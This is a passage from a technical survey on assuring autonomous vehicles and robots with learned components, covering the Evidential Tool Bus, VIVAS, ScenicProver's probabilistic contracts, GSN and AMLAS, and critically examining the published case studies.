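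6. If every sub-goal succeeds, the original goal becomes a claim too. If one fails, ETB returns the failed step.

The rules can also set how many solvers must agree. During development, a rule might call several solvers and take the first answer, while for certification it might accept an answer only if all of them agree.

A wrapper in this version of ETB was typically only a dozen lines of Python, because ETB does not prescribe any logic, file format or method. For the same reason, ETB cannot check the reasoning inside a tool. It can show that the goal follows from three claims, but, as Rushby noted, the claims themselves rest on trust in the tools that produced them.

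Writing ten wrappers does not remove the need for converters. If a formula from FRET must go to a tool that uses a different logic, somebody still has to write a converter and attach it to the bus as another tool. ETB makes the translation visible and repeatable, but it does not check that the translation preserves the formula's meaning.

### From the 2005 proposal to ETB2

Rushby's original 2005 proposal was more ambitious. Tools would publish their capabilities, and the bus would choose suitable ones without the user needing to know their names. All data would be formulas in a common logic at least as expressive as that of PVS. Each tool would also deliver evidence for its results. The evidence could be a proof that another program can check, the agreement of two different tools, a tool's good reputation, or a user's unsupported declaration. Rushby thought there should be only one such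 bus, just as there is only one World Wide Web.

In 2006, Rushby wrote each result in the form

T ⊢ E : A

meaning that tool T provides evidence E for assertion A. The evidence could be a proof that another program can check, the agreement of two different tools, a tool's good reputation, or a user's bare declaration. Rushby thought that there should be only one such bus, just as there is only one World Wide Web.

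In *Technical Area 4*, a later talk for a programme on secure vehicles run by the US defence research agency DARPA, Rushby called the version of ETB then in use "our third attempt, also the simplest". By then, SRI International, the research institute that developed ETB, was using it in another DARPA project and, with Honeywell, in a NASA project. ETB no longer included the common logic. This probably made tools easier to attach, but it gave up the part of the plan that would have addressed differences of meaning between them.

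The first implementation then lapsed. *A Farewell to Harms* (Gorczyca, Arndt et al., 2024) reports that its last change dated from 2016, and that Beyene and Ruess took up the work and connected it to Jenkins. This history is awkward for a framework meant to keep evidence usable for decades, because the stored files may survive, but nobody can repeat the workflow unless somebody maintains the software that runs it.

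The current version, ETB2, comes from fortiss, a research institute in Munich. According to fortiss' *A Tool Support for Continuous Assurance Case Creation*, each participating organisation runs a node with a query processor, separate databases for its tools, workflows, known servers and claims, and a tamper-proof store for the evidence. fortiss' *Evidential Tool Bus* adds that the tools run in containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run, and that the rules now use a logic called Cyberlogic.

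Cyberlogic is for organisations that do not fully trust each other. Ruess and Shankar (2023), in *Evidential Transactions with Cyberlogic*, write K ▷ φ for "K attests to φ", where K might be a supplier and φ a statement about its detector. The supplier signs the statement with a private key, and anybody with the matching public key can check the signature. The signature proves who made the statement, but the statement may still be false:

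(K ▷ φ) ⇏ φ

A carmaker can therefore write rules about whose checks to accept. In one example from Ruess and Shankar, an organisation accepts checks of non-critical parts from anyone in the group, but accepts checks of critical parts only from itself and one trusted partner.

Shankar, Kim and colleagues (2024) used ETB2 with RACK in an aviation workflow, described in *Continuous Safety & Security Evidence Generation, Curation and Assurance Case Construction*. The DesCert method governed how the tools generated evidence, RACK organised it, and other programs built assurance cases from it. A bus and a shared store can therefore be used together, with the bus running the tools and the store making their results easy to search.

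### A worked example: automated valet parking

*Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (Sorokin, Bouchekir and colleagues, 2024) reports the most detailed use of ETB on a system with a learned component. The researchers, from fortiss and the car supplier DENSO, worked on a car that parks itself after the driver leaves it in a drop-off zone. A planning component computes a path to a free space, and a control component follows it. The car brakes if a learned object detector recognises an obstacle within a safety distance.

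The main safety requirement is that "the ego vehicle shall not collide with pedestrians, unless its velocity is zero." The ego vehicle is the car under test. The exception avoids a problem in the clearance rule of Chang and colleagues, which a pedestrian can violate by walking up to a parked car. But this requirement sets no minimum distance, so a car that passes one centimetre from a pedestrian complies.

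The rule for the top goal looks like this, with dots in place of some arguments:

```
g1_safe_AVP(SUA, Reqs, ODD, ...) :-
    subcomponents(SUA, ...),
    g2_reqs(Reqs, Specs),
    g3_safe_components(...),
    g4_safe_system(...).
```

SUA stands for the system under assurance. The parking system counts as safe if ETB can list its components, the requirements are valid and have a formal version, each component is safe, and the system as a whole is safe. Further rules divide these sub-goals. For example, the goal for the whole system requires scenario-based testing, security monitoring, and a monitor that can enforce rules while the car operates.

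OpenSBT is a program for scenario-based testing that searches for situations in which a driving system fails. The wrapper makes it available as `g11_scenario_based_testing`, with five arguments. A "mode" marks the arguments ETB has to supply with + and those the tool fills in with −.

| Argument | Mode | Content |
|---|---|---|
| SUA | + | Location of the system to test |
| Specs | + | File with the formal requirements |
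| ODD | + | File with the limits of the operational design domain |
| ScenariosSBT | − | Test inputs for which the system failed |
| CrTests | − | Recordings of those tests, with positions and speeds over time |

When ETB reaches this sub-goal, the wrapper checks the mode, builds a command from the three inputs and runs OpenSBT. It then copies the output files into ETB's workspace and adds a claim to the database. ETB identifies the files by their hashes, so a reviewer can confirm that they are the ones OpenSBT produced.

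The tools can run in different places. OpenSBT needs a powerful computer for its simulations, while a tool that derives new ODD limits from recorded drives needs much less computing power. Sorokin and colleagues describe how two organisations could each host one of these tools on their own node, with ETB passing the updated ODD from one to the other. If the requirements change, ETB can also identify which claims it has to establish again.

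### What the completed workflow shows

A completed workflow shows that certain tools ran on certain files and that their outputs satisfied the rules. How strongly this supports a safety claim depends on the rules, which Sorokin and colleagues wrote by hand. They found this manageable for a small example but expect a full assurance case to need many more rules. They describe one wrapper in detail and leave the other tools needed for a complete case to future work. The learned detector is covered in particularly little detail. Their diagram divides its safety into sub-goals for data, model, verification and operation, but the published rules contain only one goal for perception.

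The testing goal shows why the content of the rules matters. Its evidence is a file of critical test cases, which are tests that the system failed, and this file can mean several things. If it contains a collision with a pedestrian while the car was moving within its ODD, the car has broken the main requirement, at least in simulation. If the file is empty, the search found no failures in the time available, but some may still exist. If the engineers have since corrected every failure in the file, the file is a useful record of their work, but they need new tests to show that the corrections succeeded.

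The published rules do not distinguish between these cases. The goal for the whole system requires the testing goal to succeed, but the printed wrapper adds its claim after the run without checking what OpenSBT found. `g1_safe_AVP` could therefore succeed for a car that hit pedestrians in simulation, as long as the other sub-goals also succeeded. Sorokin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not prove the validity of individual claims, such as whether OpenSBT's test cases are truly critical or whether other failures exist. They suggest adding confidence scores to the rules.

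A more basic repair would be to add a sub-goal that reads the file and succeeds only if the file contains no unresolved violation within the ODD. Resolute's approach to negative findings would also help. It requires a separate claim for a violation, with rules that succeed only if a tool has found a violation. OpenSBT's failing tests would then support the claim "the system violates the requirement", so readers would not mistake them for evidence of safety.

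The wrapper itself can contain errors. The printed version reads both the requirements and the ODD from the second argument, although the ODD is the third. It also writes its results to the third and fourth arguments instead of the fourth and fifth. These errors may exist only in the publication. But if the wrapper ran as printed, OpenSBT could receive the wrong file as its ODD, and the hashes would identify the results of the wrong test. Engineers therefore have to test wrappers as carefully as the tools they connect.

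### VIVAS and the test that did not take place

VIVAS, a framework developed for the European Space Agency, checks whether a test produced the intended situation, which the valet parking workflow does not do. Solenix's *VIVAS Executive Summary Report* (2023) describes four steps in a fixed order. A model checker generates abstract scenarios from a simplified model of the system, a second program turns them into detailed ones, a simulator runs them, and a monitor examines the recordings. The project tried this on a simulated planetary rover that used machine learning to predict its resource use and to spot unusual objects in images.

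Goyal, Griggio and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Generation of Scenarios for System-level Simulation-based Verification of Autonomous Driving Systems*, applied VIVAS to Interfuser, a learned driving program, in the CARLA simulator. Their simplified model has three cars on a three-lane motorway. To generate a scenario, they ask the model checker to prove that the scenario is impossible:

¬F(A ∧ XF B)

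F means "at some moment", X again means "at the next moment", and A and B are two arrangements of the other cars around the car under test. The formula states that B never occurs after A. Any counterexample the model checker finds is a sequence of movements that leads from A to B, which the simulator can then try to reproduce.

Goyal and colleagues selected 144 of the 4,096 combinations of arrangements. The model checker found a sequence for every one, usually in less than ten seconds. They ran each scenario three times, with the other cars starting slightly ahead of the test car, level with it or slightly behind it, for a total of 432 runs. Their published totals imply the following results, where a collision means the test car hit a vehicle in front of it.

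| | No collision | Collision |
|---|---|---|
| The planned scenario took place | 161 | 25 |
| The planned scenario did not take place | 197 | 49 |

No collision occurred in 358 runs, or 83 percent, but in 197 of these, more than half, the planned scenario never took place. The pass rate alone would not show this. Across all three starting positions, the simulator reproduced only 81 of the 144 scenarios. VIVAS excludes runs in which the planned scenario did not occur from its coverage figures but still reports them, because a collision in an unplanned situation may also reveal a fault.

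The starting positions had a large effect. The test car collided in 3 runs when the others started ahead, 17 when they started level, and 54 when they started behind. The simplified model gave no reason to expect this, since it can generate the same scenarios from any of these starting positions.

Interfuser may not have caused every collision. In one that Goyal and colleagues examined, the program kept accelerating for more than two seconds and seems to have misjudged the other car's position. But the simulated cars also moved in ways that the simplified model ruled out. The model limited acceleration to 5.6 m/s² and braking to 4.6 m/s², while some cars in CARLA accelerated at up to 12 m/s² and braked at more than 15 m/s². In some runs, the other cars crashed into each other, which the model also ruled out. A proof based on the model's limits would therefore not apply to the cars in the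 simulator, even if one workflow had produced and stored both the proof and the simulation results.

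## Combining proofs, tests and assumptions into one guarantee

A workflow that runs a theorem prover and a simulator and stores both results may still not show how safe the whole car is. To calculate that, engineers have to express different kinds of results in one form. ScenicProver, which Vin and colleagues built on the scenario language Scenic, attaches a probability to each contract and combines the probabilities by rules that its developers have proved correct. Probabilistic contracts go back at least to *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (2008). ScenicProver also supplies the probabilities, taking them from simulations, proofs or suppliers' specifications.

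### Contracts and verification procedures

A contract C is a pair (A, G), where A is an assumption and G a guarantee. ScenicProver evaluates both on a trace, the step-by-step record of one run. The trace satisfies the contract if this formula is true of it:

A ⇒ G

A contract can have a high probability of being satisfied simply because its assumption rarely holds. For example, a radar's contract may assume that the vehicle ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide, and guarantee that the measured distance is within 0.1 metres of the true one. Behind a motorcycle the assumption is false, so any reading satisfies the contract. Similarly, a car may obey a rule about braking for pedestrians on most drives only because no pedestrian appears.

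A Scenic program determines how likely each trace is. Write T for this distribution and P(T ⊨ C) for the probability that a trace drawn from it satisfies C. A verification procedure V takes T and a confidence level c, and returns a lower bound p on P(T ⊨ C). The procedure is sound if

P[V(T, c) ≤ P(T ⊨ C)] ≥ c

Every result thus has two percentages, a bound p that describes the system and a confidence c that describes how reliable the procedure is. If engineers repeated a procedure many times with new random samples at 99.9 percent confidence, at most about one repetition in a thousand would return a bound above the true probability.

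A procedure based on tests runs n simulations, counts the successes and converts the count into a bound with a standard statistical formula, the Clopper–Pearson interval. If all n runs succeed, the formula reduces to

p = (1 − c)^(1/n)

so 1,000 runs without a failure support a bound of 99.3 percent at 99.9 percent confidence. A procedure based on proof hands the proof to Lean 4, a proof checker, and returns 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 if not. Engineers can also enter a probability and a confidence by hand, for instance from a supplier's data sheet, and ScenicProver then marks the contract as assumed.

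### How the doubts add up

Suppose the perception contract and the braking contract each hold in at least 99 percent of runs. Perception then fails in at most 1 percent of runs, and so do the brakes. At worst these are different runs, so that something fails in 2 percent of them. In general, for lower bounds p₁ and p₂,

P(both contracts hold) ≥ 1 − (1 − p₁) − (1 − p₂) = p₁ + p₂ − 1

By the union bound, the probability that at least one of the two parts fails is at most the sum of their failure probabilities. The bounds on those two probabilities could themselves be wrong. If they come from independent procedures with confidence levels c₁ and c₂, both are correct with probability at least c₁c₂, which becomes the confidence of the combined result. For example, if each part holds with probability at least 99 percent, at 99.9 percent confidence, then both hold with probability at least 98 percent,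 at about 99.8 percent confidence.

The combined guarantee is much weaker for longer chains. If each part is guaranteed at 99 percent, a chain of ten parts is guaranteed at only 90 percent, and a chain of a hundred has no guarantee. To reach 99 percent with ten parts, engineers have to show 99.9 percent for each one, which takes 6,905 simulations without a failure per part instead of 688.

The rule holds whether or not the parts fail together. If their failures were independent, all ten parts would work in 90.4 percent of runs, just above the bound. If the same fog made all ten fail at once, the true figure could be as high as 99 percent. Correlated failures can therefore make the bound too pessimistic but never too optimistic. The rule also does not account for redundancy, where one of two detectors is enough. To include redundancy in the guarantee, engineers need evidence that the detectors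 do not miss the same people.

ScenicProver uses five operators to build larger contracts from smaller ones. A program called Pacti calculates many of the resulting contracts.

| Operator | Use | Resulting bound |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | Joins the contracts of different components | p₁ + p₂ − 1 |
| Conjunction | Joins two contracts on one component, each under its own assumption | p₁ + p₂ − 1 |
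| Strong merge | Guarantees both G₁ and G₂, but only when both assumptions hold | p₁ + p₂ − 1 |
| Refinement | Replaces a contract with a weaker one that follows from it | p₁ |
| Weak merge | Guarantees G₁ or G₂ when at least one assumption holds | Weighted average of p₁ and p₂ |

Refinement needs a proof that the weaker contract follows from the stronger one. If Pacti cannot find a proof, the engineer has to write it in Lean. None of the operators can repair a mismatch in meaning, such as two components measuring distance from different points. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes the general point that contracts are insufficient unless the interfaces between components preserve the meanings the contracts depend on.

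### Proving some conditions and testing the rest

Suppose engineers have proved that a car measures distance accurately in dry weather behind wide vehicles. They still need evidence for rain and for narrow vehicles, but testing the conditions that the proof already covers would waste simulations. The weak merge, which Vin and colleagues introduced, lets them skip those tests. Let A₁ be the conditions that the proof covers, with bound p₁, and let p₂ be the bound for all other conditions. The merged contract then holds with probability at least

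p₁ · P(A₁) + p₂ · (1 − P(A₁))

A proof makes p₁ equal to 1. If the proof covers 35 percent of scenes and tests support 93 percent for the others, the combined guarantee is 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.93, or about 95.5 percent.

In practice, ScenicProver does not need the value of P(A₁). It draws scenes at random, counts each one within A₁ as a success without simulating it, and simulates the others. This works only if the start of a scene is enough to determine whether the proof applies. That is easy when the proof depends on the weather or the width of the car ahead, which stay the same throughout a run, and harder when it depends on something like a sudden gust of wind.

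The merged contract guarantees only that G₁ or G₂ holds, which could be too weak if the two differ. In both case studies by Vin and colleagues, G₁ and G₂ are the same, so merging does not weaken the guarantee.

### The emergency-braking study

The simulated car in the first study must stay more than five metres behind the car ahead. It estimates the distance as the median of readings from a radar, a laser sensor and a camera. A safety filter triggers full braking when the estimate gets too low. The guarantee covers only cases in which the car under test starts from a standstill and neither car exceeds 5.4 metres per second (about 19 km/h).

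The suppliers specify the radar's accuracy behind wide vehicles and the laser's accuracy in clear weather. When both conditions hold, the median of the three distance readings is accurate whatever the camera reports, because if two readings lie within 0.1 metres of the true distance, the median is either one of them or between them. Vin and colleagues used this argument, with proofs in Lean, for the 35 percent of scenes that meet both conditions, and simulated the rest. They also proved that the safety filter orders full braking when it should, and assumed that the brakes respond properly in at least 99 percent of cases, at 99.9 percent confidence.

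Eight hours of simulation gave a bound of 94.59 percent, against 91.55 percent for testing the system as a monolith, both at 99.8 percent confidence. With the weak merge, 15 minutes of simulation gave a stronger result than eight hours without it. The published assurance cases show where the figures come from.

| | Without weak merge | With weak merge |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes counted | 3,594 | 5,519 |
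| Scenes simulated | 3,594 | 3,643 |
| Runs with an inaccurate distance | 220 | 197 |
| Bound for perception (99.9% confidence) | 92.55% | 95.59% |
| Assumed bound for the brakes (99.9% confidence) | 99% | 99% |
| Bound for the car (99.8% confidence) | 91.55% | 94.59% |

The baseline combines a test of perception with the same assumed figure for the brakes, so it is not really a test of the whole car. A run counted as a failure if the distance estimate was ever off by more than 0.1 metres, even if the car stopped in time. An end-to-end test would count a run as a failure only if the car came too close, and might support a higher bound than either figure in the table.

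The counts also give reason to doubt whether the proof applies. If the simulated radar and laser met their specifications, failures would occur only in the 65 percent of scenes outside the proved conditions, where the failure rate was 5.4 percent. The baseline sampled all conditions, so about 126 of its 3,594 runs should have failed, but 220 did, far more than chance would explain. The simulated sensors may sometimes have broken the specifications that the proof relies on, or the two tests may have differed in some other way, and the counts are not enough to tell which. If the sensors did break their specifications, the proof does not apply even to the simulated car, and the bound of 94.59 percent is no longer justified.

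A Lean proof also depends on someone writing the right formula. The median filter formula printed in the assurance case compares the first reading with the second twice and never with the third. For readings of 20, 30 and 21 metres, it gives 30 instead of 21. The error may exist only in the publication. However, if the camera is not the second input, the faulty filter would still be accurate whenever the radar and laser are, so Lean could accept the safety proof without exposing the fault.

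### The drone study

The second study simulates a drone flying along a wall in the wind. Its baseline is cleaner because Vin and colleagues tested the whole drone in both cases. The drone has to stay at least a metre from the wall and the ground, and keep approaching each while it is far away. It locates itself by satellite and by visual-inertial odometry, which estimates movement from camera images and motion sensors. The assumed specifications limit each sensor's error to 0.3 metres in good satellite reception and light wind. Another assumption limits how far the drone's velocity can differ from the commanded velocity.

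These assumptions, together with proofs about the controllers and the filter, covered 53 percent of scenes without simulation. After eight hours, the bound was 99.81 percent, compared with 99.61 percent for whole-drone testing, both at 99.9 percent confidence. The confidence is higher than in the braking study because only one result here is statistical.

Neither test produced a failure, so both bounds depend only on the number of scenes. The whole-drone test had 1,752 successful runs, which gives a bound of 0.001^(1/1752), or 99.61 percent. The combined analysis included 1,738 simulated scenes and another 1,980 covered by the proofs and assumptions, which gives 0.001^(1/3718), or 99.81 percent. The simulations provide about equally strong evidence in both analyses, so the improvement comes entirely from the scenes that were not simulated and is only as reliable as the specifications used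 to cover them.

### What the bounds take for granted

ScenicProver treated the suppliers' specifications in both studies as certain. If the specifications for the drone failed in just 0.4 percent of the scenes they cover, the drone's bound could drop by 0.4 × 0.53, or about 0.2 percentage points, which would cancel its advantage over ordinary testing.

Vin and colleagues also assume that engineers obtain all their evidence independently. This assumption hardly matters for the statistics, because if two procedures each have 99.9 percent confidence, the union bound gives at least 99.8 percent confidence that both are right, however their errors are related. Shared modelling errors are more dangerous, because the confidence level accounts only for random sampling error. If a simulator overestimates grip on every wet road, its braking and steering tests will both be too favourable, even with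 a million runs each.

The shares of 35 and 53 percent depend on the scenes that the Scenic programs generate. In a region with more rain, the laser's specification would cover less of the driving, so the bound would change even for the same car.

The studies provide little information about learned components. Each sensor in the braking study is a small program that takes the true distance from the simulator and adds an error. The "learned" camera uses no images or neural network and only adds a small amount of random noise. This noise model cannot reproduce a detector that misses the same person in every frame. The proof is strong because it does not depend on the camera. That is sensible where two other sensors have trustworthy specifications, but it does not help with a task that only a learned component can do.

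### Carrying a guarantee into the real world

The bounds hold for the simulated system, and Vin and colleagues leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, address this problem for robot arms. They run a small number of real trials, repeat each one in simulation with the same objects and positions, and use the difference to correct a much larger set of simulations. With n pairs and N additional simulations, their estimate of real performance is

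(1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ) + (1/(n + N)) Σ fⱼ

where Yᵢ is the result of a real trial, fᵢ the result of its simulated twin, and the second sum covers all the simulations. If the robot succeeds in 95 percent of simulations, but does four points worse in the real trials than in their twins, the estimate is 91 percent. The method also gives a confidence interval. To get an interval of similar width, it needed 20 to 25 percent fewer real trials than testing without simulation. When the simulator was too unlike reality, it saved nothing.

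This works better for average performance than for rare failures. If a fault occurs in one real trial in a hundred and never in the simulator, fifty real trials would miss it about 60 percent of the time. Establishing a bound like the drone's 99.81 percent would take far more than fifty real flights.

A guarantee can also fail because the environment changes. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) use data from one environment to build a model in which each change of state has a range of probabilities instead of a single value. A model checker finds 1 − β, the lowest probability of safe behaviour that these ranges allow. They then collect data in a new environment and calculate 1 − γ, the probability that the new environment's probabilities fall within the ranges. The final guarantee keeps the two figures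 separate. With confidence 1 − γ, the system is safe in the new environment with probability at least 1 − β.

In a simulated navigation task, 1 − γ was between 65 and 78 percent for four sets of data from the original environment. It was zero for ten altered environments, in which the success rate had dropped from 100 percent to about 50 percent or less. Peper and colleagues excluded milder changes because they could not be certain whether the model still applied. Because 1 − γ is the median over all the states in the model, it can be high even if the model fits badly in a minority of states, which may be the dangerous ones.

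Widening the assumed ranges makes a new environment more likely to fall within them but lowers the level of safety that can be guaranteed. Engineers can choose a stronger guarantee that may not apply or a weaker one that probably does, and a single combined figure would hide that choice.

### Using several methods without a total

Many projects combine methods without calculating an overall probability. *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues, 2020) applies a different method to each part of a simulated NASA Mars rover, which has a program that decides where to drive. A model checker for decision-making programs examined the choices, the program verifier Dafny examined how the rover interprets its sensors, and a third tool examined the messages to the wheels, arm and mast. During the simulation, runtime monitors checked some of the assumptions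 used in the Dafny verification, such as that wind and radiation readings are positive.

These results are only loosely connected. One proof establishes that whenever the rover sets off for waypoint A, it will eventually believe that it has arrived. Whether it has actually arrived depends on the wheels and the position estimate, which the proof does not cover. Cardoso and colleagues left linking their results to future work.

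Contracts can provide such links without probabilities. In *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021) did this for an air taxi with a human pilot and a software copilot. They used contracts for the pilot, the copilot and the sensors to prove that the aircraft does not switch sensors if the pilot disagrees with a warning. A separate tool checked that the copilot's program meets its own contract. Nobody can verify the pilot this way, so they assumed in the pilot's contract that the pilot responds to every warning about a sensor, and left late or missing responses to future work. A cockpit display can enforce some assumptions, for example by disabling the button for an aborted landing when the aircraft is not landing, but others need trials with real pilots.

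Corroborative verification means checking the same requirement with several methods and investigating any disagreement between the results. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) applies it to a robot that hands objects to people. One version of the requirement was that at least 95 percent of handovers succeed, and a more lenient version for research use required at least 60 percent.

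| Method | First result | After correcting the models |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking | 100.0% | 88.0% |
| Simulation | 80% of 100 runs | 87.8% of 500 runs |
| Experiments with ten volunteers | 88% of 100 handovers | Not repeated |

The disagreements between the methods were more informative than their final match. The simulated robot dropped the object in 20 percent of runs, but the real one did so in 3 of 100 tests, so Webster and colleagues gave the simulator more realistic weights, materials and joint limits. The formal model left out dropped objects. It also let the robot reread its sensors until they gave the right answer, although the measured error rates applied to whole handovers. Correcting both problems lowered the model's result from almost 100 percent to 88.2 percent. The larger set of simulations also revealed a crash in the robot's control program that had not occurred in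 the experiments, and including it lowered the result to 88.0 percent.

Webster and colleagues tuned both models to the experiments, so the three matching figures are not independent measurements. They report an average of 87.9 percent, plus or minus 0.1. That margin reflects how closely the methods agree and is of little use for estimating the robot's true success rate. With 88 successes in 100 handovers, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 80 to 94 percent. This is still enough to conclude that the robot meets the lenient requirement and fails the strict one, at least for trained and cooperative users.

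If the methods still disagree after several corrections, Webster and colleagues suggest using the lowest figure. For example, results of 92, 98 and 93 percent would all support a claim of at least 92 percent reliability. This is a reasonable working rule, but it does not provide a bound in ScenicProver's sense, because all three figures may be too high for the same reason. Webster and colleagues warn against running model checking and tests on one shared model, because any errors in the model would affect both.

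### One number or several

A developer can compare a single bound directly with the regulator's requirement, which in the braking example is a minimum distance in a given percentage of cases at a given confidence. The developer can also use the calculation to see where more work would raise the bound. For example, showing that the brakes respond properly in 99.9 percent of cases instead of 99 would raise the car's bound from 94.59 to 95.49 percent. If the developer retrains the camera, the proof about the safety filter and the figure for the brakes remain usable.

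But the bound of 94.59 percent does not show how much of it rests on trust, because tests alone could produce the same figure as an argument that depends on two data sheets. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) argue that no single measurement can capture confidence in a safety argument, and that assessors should also consider the objections to it and the doubts that remain.

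Combining guarantees is difficult partly because a probability can express two different things. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) states that the doubt about a conclusion is at most the sum of the doubts about the claims that support it, which looks just like ScenicProver's rule. But in *Assurance 2.0* a doubt of 1 percent means that an assessor is 99 percent sure that a claim is true, while in ScenicProver a bound of 99 percent means that a part may fail in one run in a hundred. If an assessor is 99 percent sure of the radar's specification, the remaining doubt should lower the confidence level from 99.8 to about 98.8 percent. It should not lower the bound, because a false specification might be false in every run.

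Adding doubts is sound but often very conservative, as *Assurance 2.0* acknowledges. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) considers it suitable mainly for small arguments in which every claim is already well supported. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, have since proposed different calculations depending on how independent and diverse the supporting claims are. These calculations may give less pessimistic results, but assessors must also justify their judgement of independence.

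Another option is to carry several numbers through the argument. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) gives each claim separate values for belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. A claim with values of 0.57, 0.30 and 0.13 has substantial evidence against it, so its developer should look for a fault. A claim with values of 0.57, 0 and 0.43 has no evidence against it but too little evidence overall, so its developer should run more tests. The method can also show how far confidence in the conclusion drops when an assessor stops believing one assumption.

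ScenicProver already offers some of this. It lists every contract that contributed to the final bound below the bound itself, and marks each as proved, tested or assumed. A regulator who learns that the radar's specification was wrong can use this list to find the results that depend on it, which they couldn't do with the bound alone.

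## Building the argument that links evidence to a safety claim

A developer who wants to put a car on the road will have more evidence than one ScenicProver bound. They may also have a proof about the planner, a report on the training images, simulation logs and a supplier's data sheet for the brakes. All of these can be correct and the car still unsafe, for example because none of them covers a pedestrian lying in the road, or because the proof is about an earlier version of the planner. Anyone who receives only the reports has to guess which danger each one addresses, whether together they address every danger, and why a miss rate of, for example, 7 percent should be low enough. In an assurance case, the developer answers these questions in writing so that other people can check and dispute the answers. The rules of the Evidential Tool Bus give the steps of such an argument without the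 reasons for them.

### A small argument in Goal Structuring Notation

The most common way to draw an assurance case is the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Tim Kelly developed in 1998. A GSN diagram is a tree with the main claim, called a goal, at the top. A strategy explains how the author divides a goal into smaller ones, and each branch ends in a "solution", GSN's word for evidence. Context fixes what a goal refers to, an assumption is something the author takes to be true, and a justification gives the reason for a step. A small argument for a pedestrian detector could contain these elements:

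| Label | Element | Content | Attached to |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Goal | The detector is safe enough for use in emergency braking | |
| C1 | Context | Rural roads, clear daylight, at most 70 km/h | G1 |
| A1 | Assumption | The radar reports every object on a collision course | G1 |
| S1 | Strategy | Treat missed pedestrians and false alarms separately | G1 |
| G2 | Goal | The detector misses at most 7 percent of pedestrians within 50 metres | S1 |
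| G3 | Goal | The detector raises a false alarm in at most 0.1 percent of images | S1 |
| Sn1 | Solution | Results on test images that the developers never used | G2, G3 |

If the author has not yet supported G3, a hollow diamond under it marks it as undeveloped.

The test results in Sn1 may establish G2 and G3, but testing on images cannot show that G2 and G3 together are enough for G1. That step is a judgement about how often cars meet pedestrians and how many images the car gets before it has to brake. The diagram makes the step easy to find, and a careful author would attach a justification to it.

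### The six stages of AMLAS

GSN does not prescribe what to claim about a neural network. The University of York's method for deciding what to claim is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets it out as a series of activities and ready-made argument patterns. The table follows the updated description in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025).

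| Stage | Consumes | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component | Safety requirements for the component |
| 2. Requirements | The component's safety requirements | Measurable requirements for the model, and a check that they preserve the original intent |
| 3. Data | The model's requirements | Data requirements; separate development, internal test and verification data; a log of how the team made them |
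| 4. Learning | Development data, internal test data, the model's requirements | A trained model, a log of design decisions, internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The model, its requirements, verification data | Results of independent tests and, where possible, proofs |
| 6. Deployment | The model, descriptions of the system and its surroundings | A list of deployment assumptions, a check of the hardware and software, integration test results |

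Teams carry out these stages alongside development and return to earlier ones when a later stage exposes a problem. If the model fails in fog, for example, they may need more foggy images (stage 3) or a different requirement (stage 2).

At the end of each stage, the team fills in a pattern, a GSN diagram with blanks in curly brackets. The top goal of the first pattern is "{ML component} satisfies its allocated system safety requirements in the defined environment". The team replaces the bracketed words with, say, "The object detection component" and attaches the documents that describe the environment, the system and the requirements.

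The top goal of the verification pattern is "{ML safety requirement} is satisfied". The team fills in the blank in braces and repeats the pattern for each requirement. If the evidence is a test, the team has to argue that the model passed, that the test data were adequate for the requirement, that the test platform resembles the real one, and that the testers were independent of the developers. If the evidence is a proof, the team has to show that the property holds, that the mathematical model matches the network and its surroundings, and that the property captures the intent of the requirement. A result from a tool such as Marabou supports only the first of these three claims.

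The first pattern also assumes that an earlier hazard analysis found the right safety requirements, which AMLAS does not examine. Hawkins and colleagues leave the safety case for the whole vehicle to support this assumption, so a complete AMLAS argument can show at most that one component meets the safety requirements assigned to it. Paterson and colleagues add that several questions remain open within the method, including how to set precise metrics for the model's requirements, how to justify the data requirements in terms of safety, and how to monitor whether the requirements and verification evidence stay valid throughout the system's life.

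### One claim about a pedestrian detector

The questions about metrics and data both come up in SMIRK, an open-source emergency-braking system that runs in a driving simulator. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a full AMLAS case for the system's learned part, and they believe it was the first comprehensive use of the method by people outside York. Although they limited the ODD to a single-lane rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, the case still required 34 documents, datasets and other items.

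The claim that SMIRK does not miss pedestrians begins with a hazard workshop, where participants identified two hazards. In the first, SMIRK misses a pedestrian, which is likely to be fatal, although the driver can still brake. In the second, it brakes for a "ghost", which the driver cannot counteract. The resulting system requirement is that SMIRK brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.

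The "if" became a requirement that the learned component identify pedestrians whenever the radar predicts a collision within four seconds. At 70 km/h a car travels 78 metres in four seconds, which fits the 80-metre range in the numerical targets. Within that range the component must be 93 percent accurate. It may miss at most 7 percent of pedestrians within 50 metres. In 99 percent of sequences of five consecutive images, it must miss a pedestrian in no more than one image.

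The last target is the strictest. If a detector missed 7 percent of images independently, the share of five-image sequences with at most one miss would be

0.93⁵ + 5 × 0.07 × 0.93⁴ ≈ 0.958

or 96 percent, well short of 99. With independent misses, the detector could miss only about 3.3 percent of images. The sequence target is also closer to what matters for safety, since a car can tolerate one missed image more easily than several in a row.

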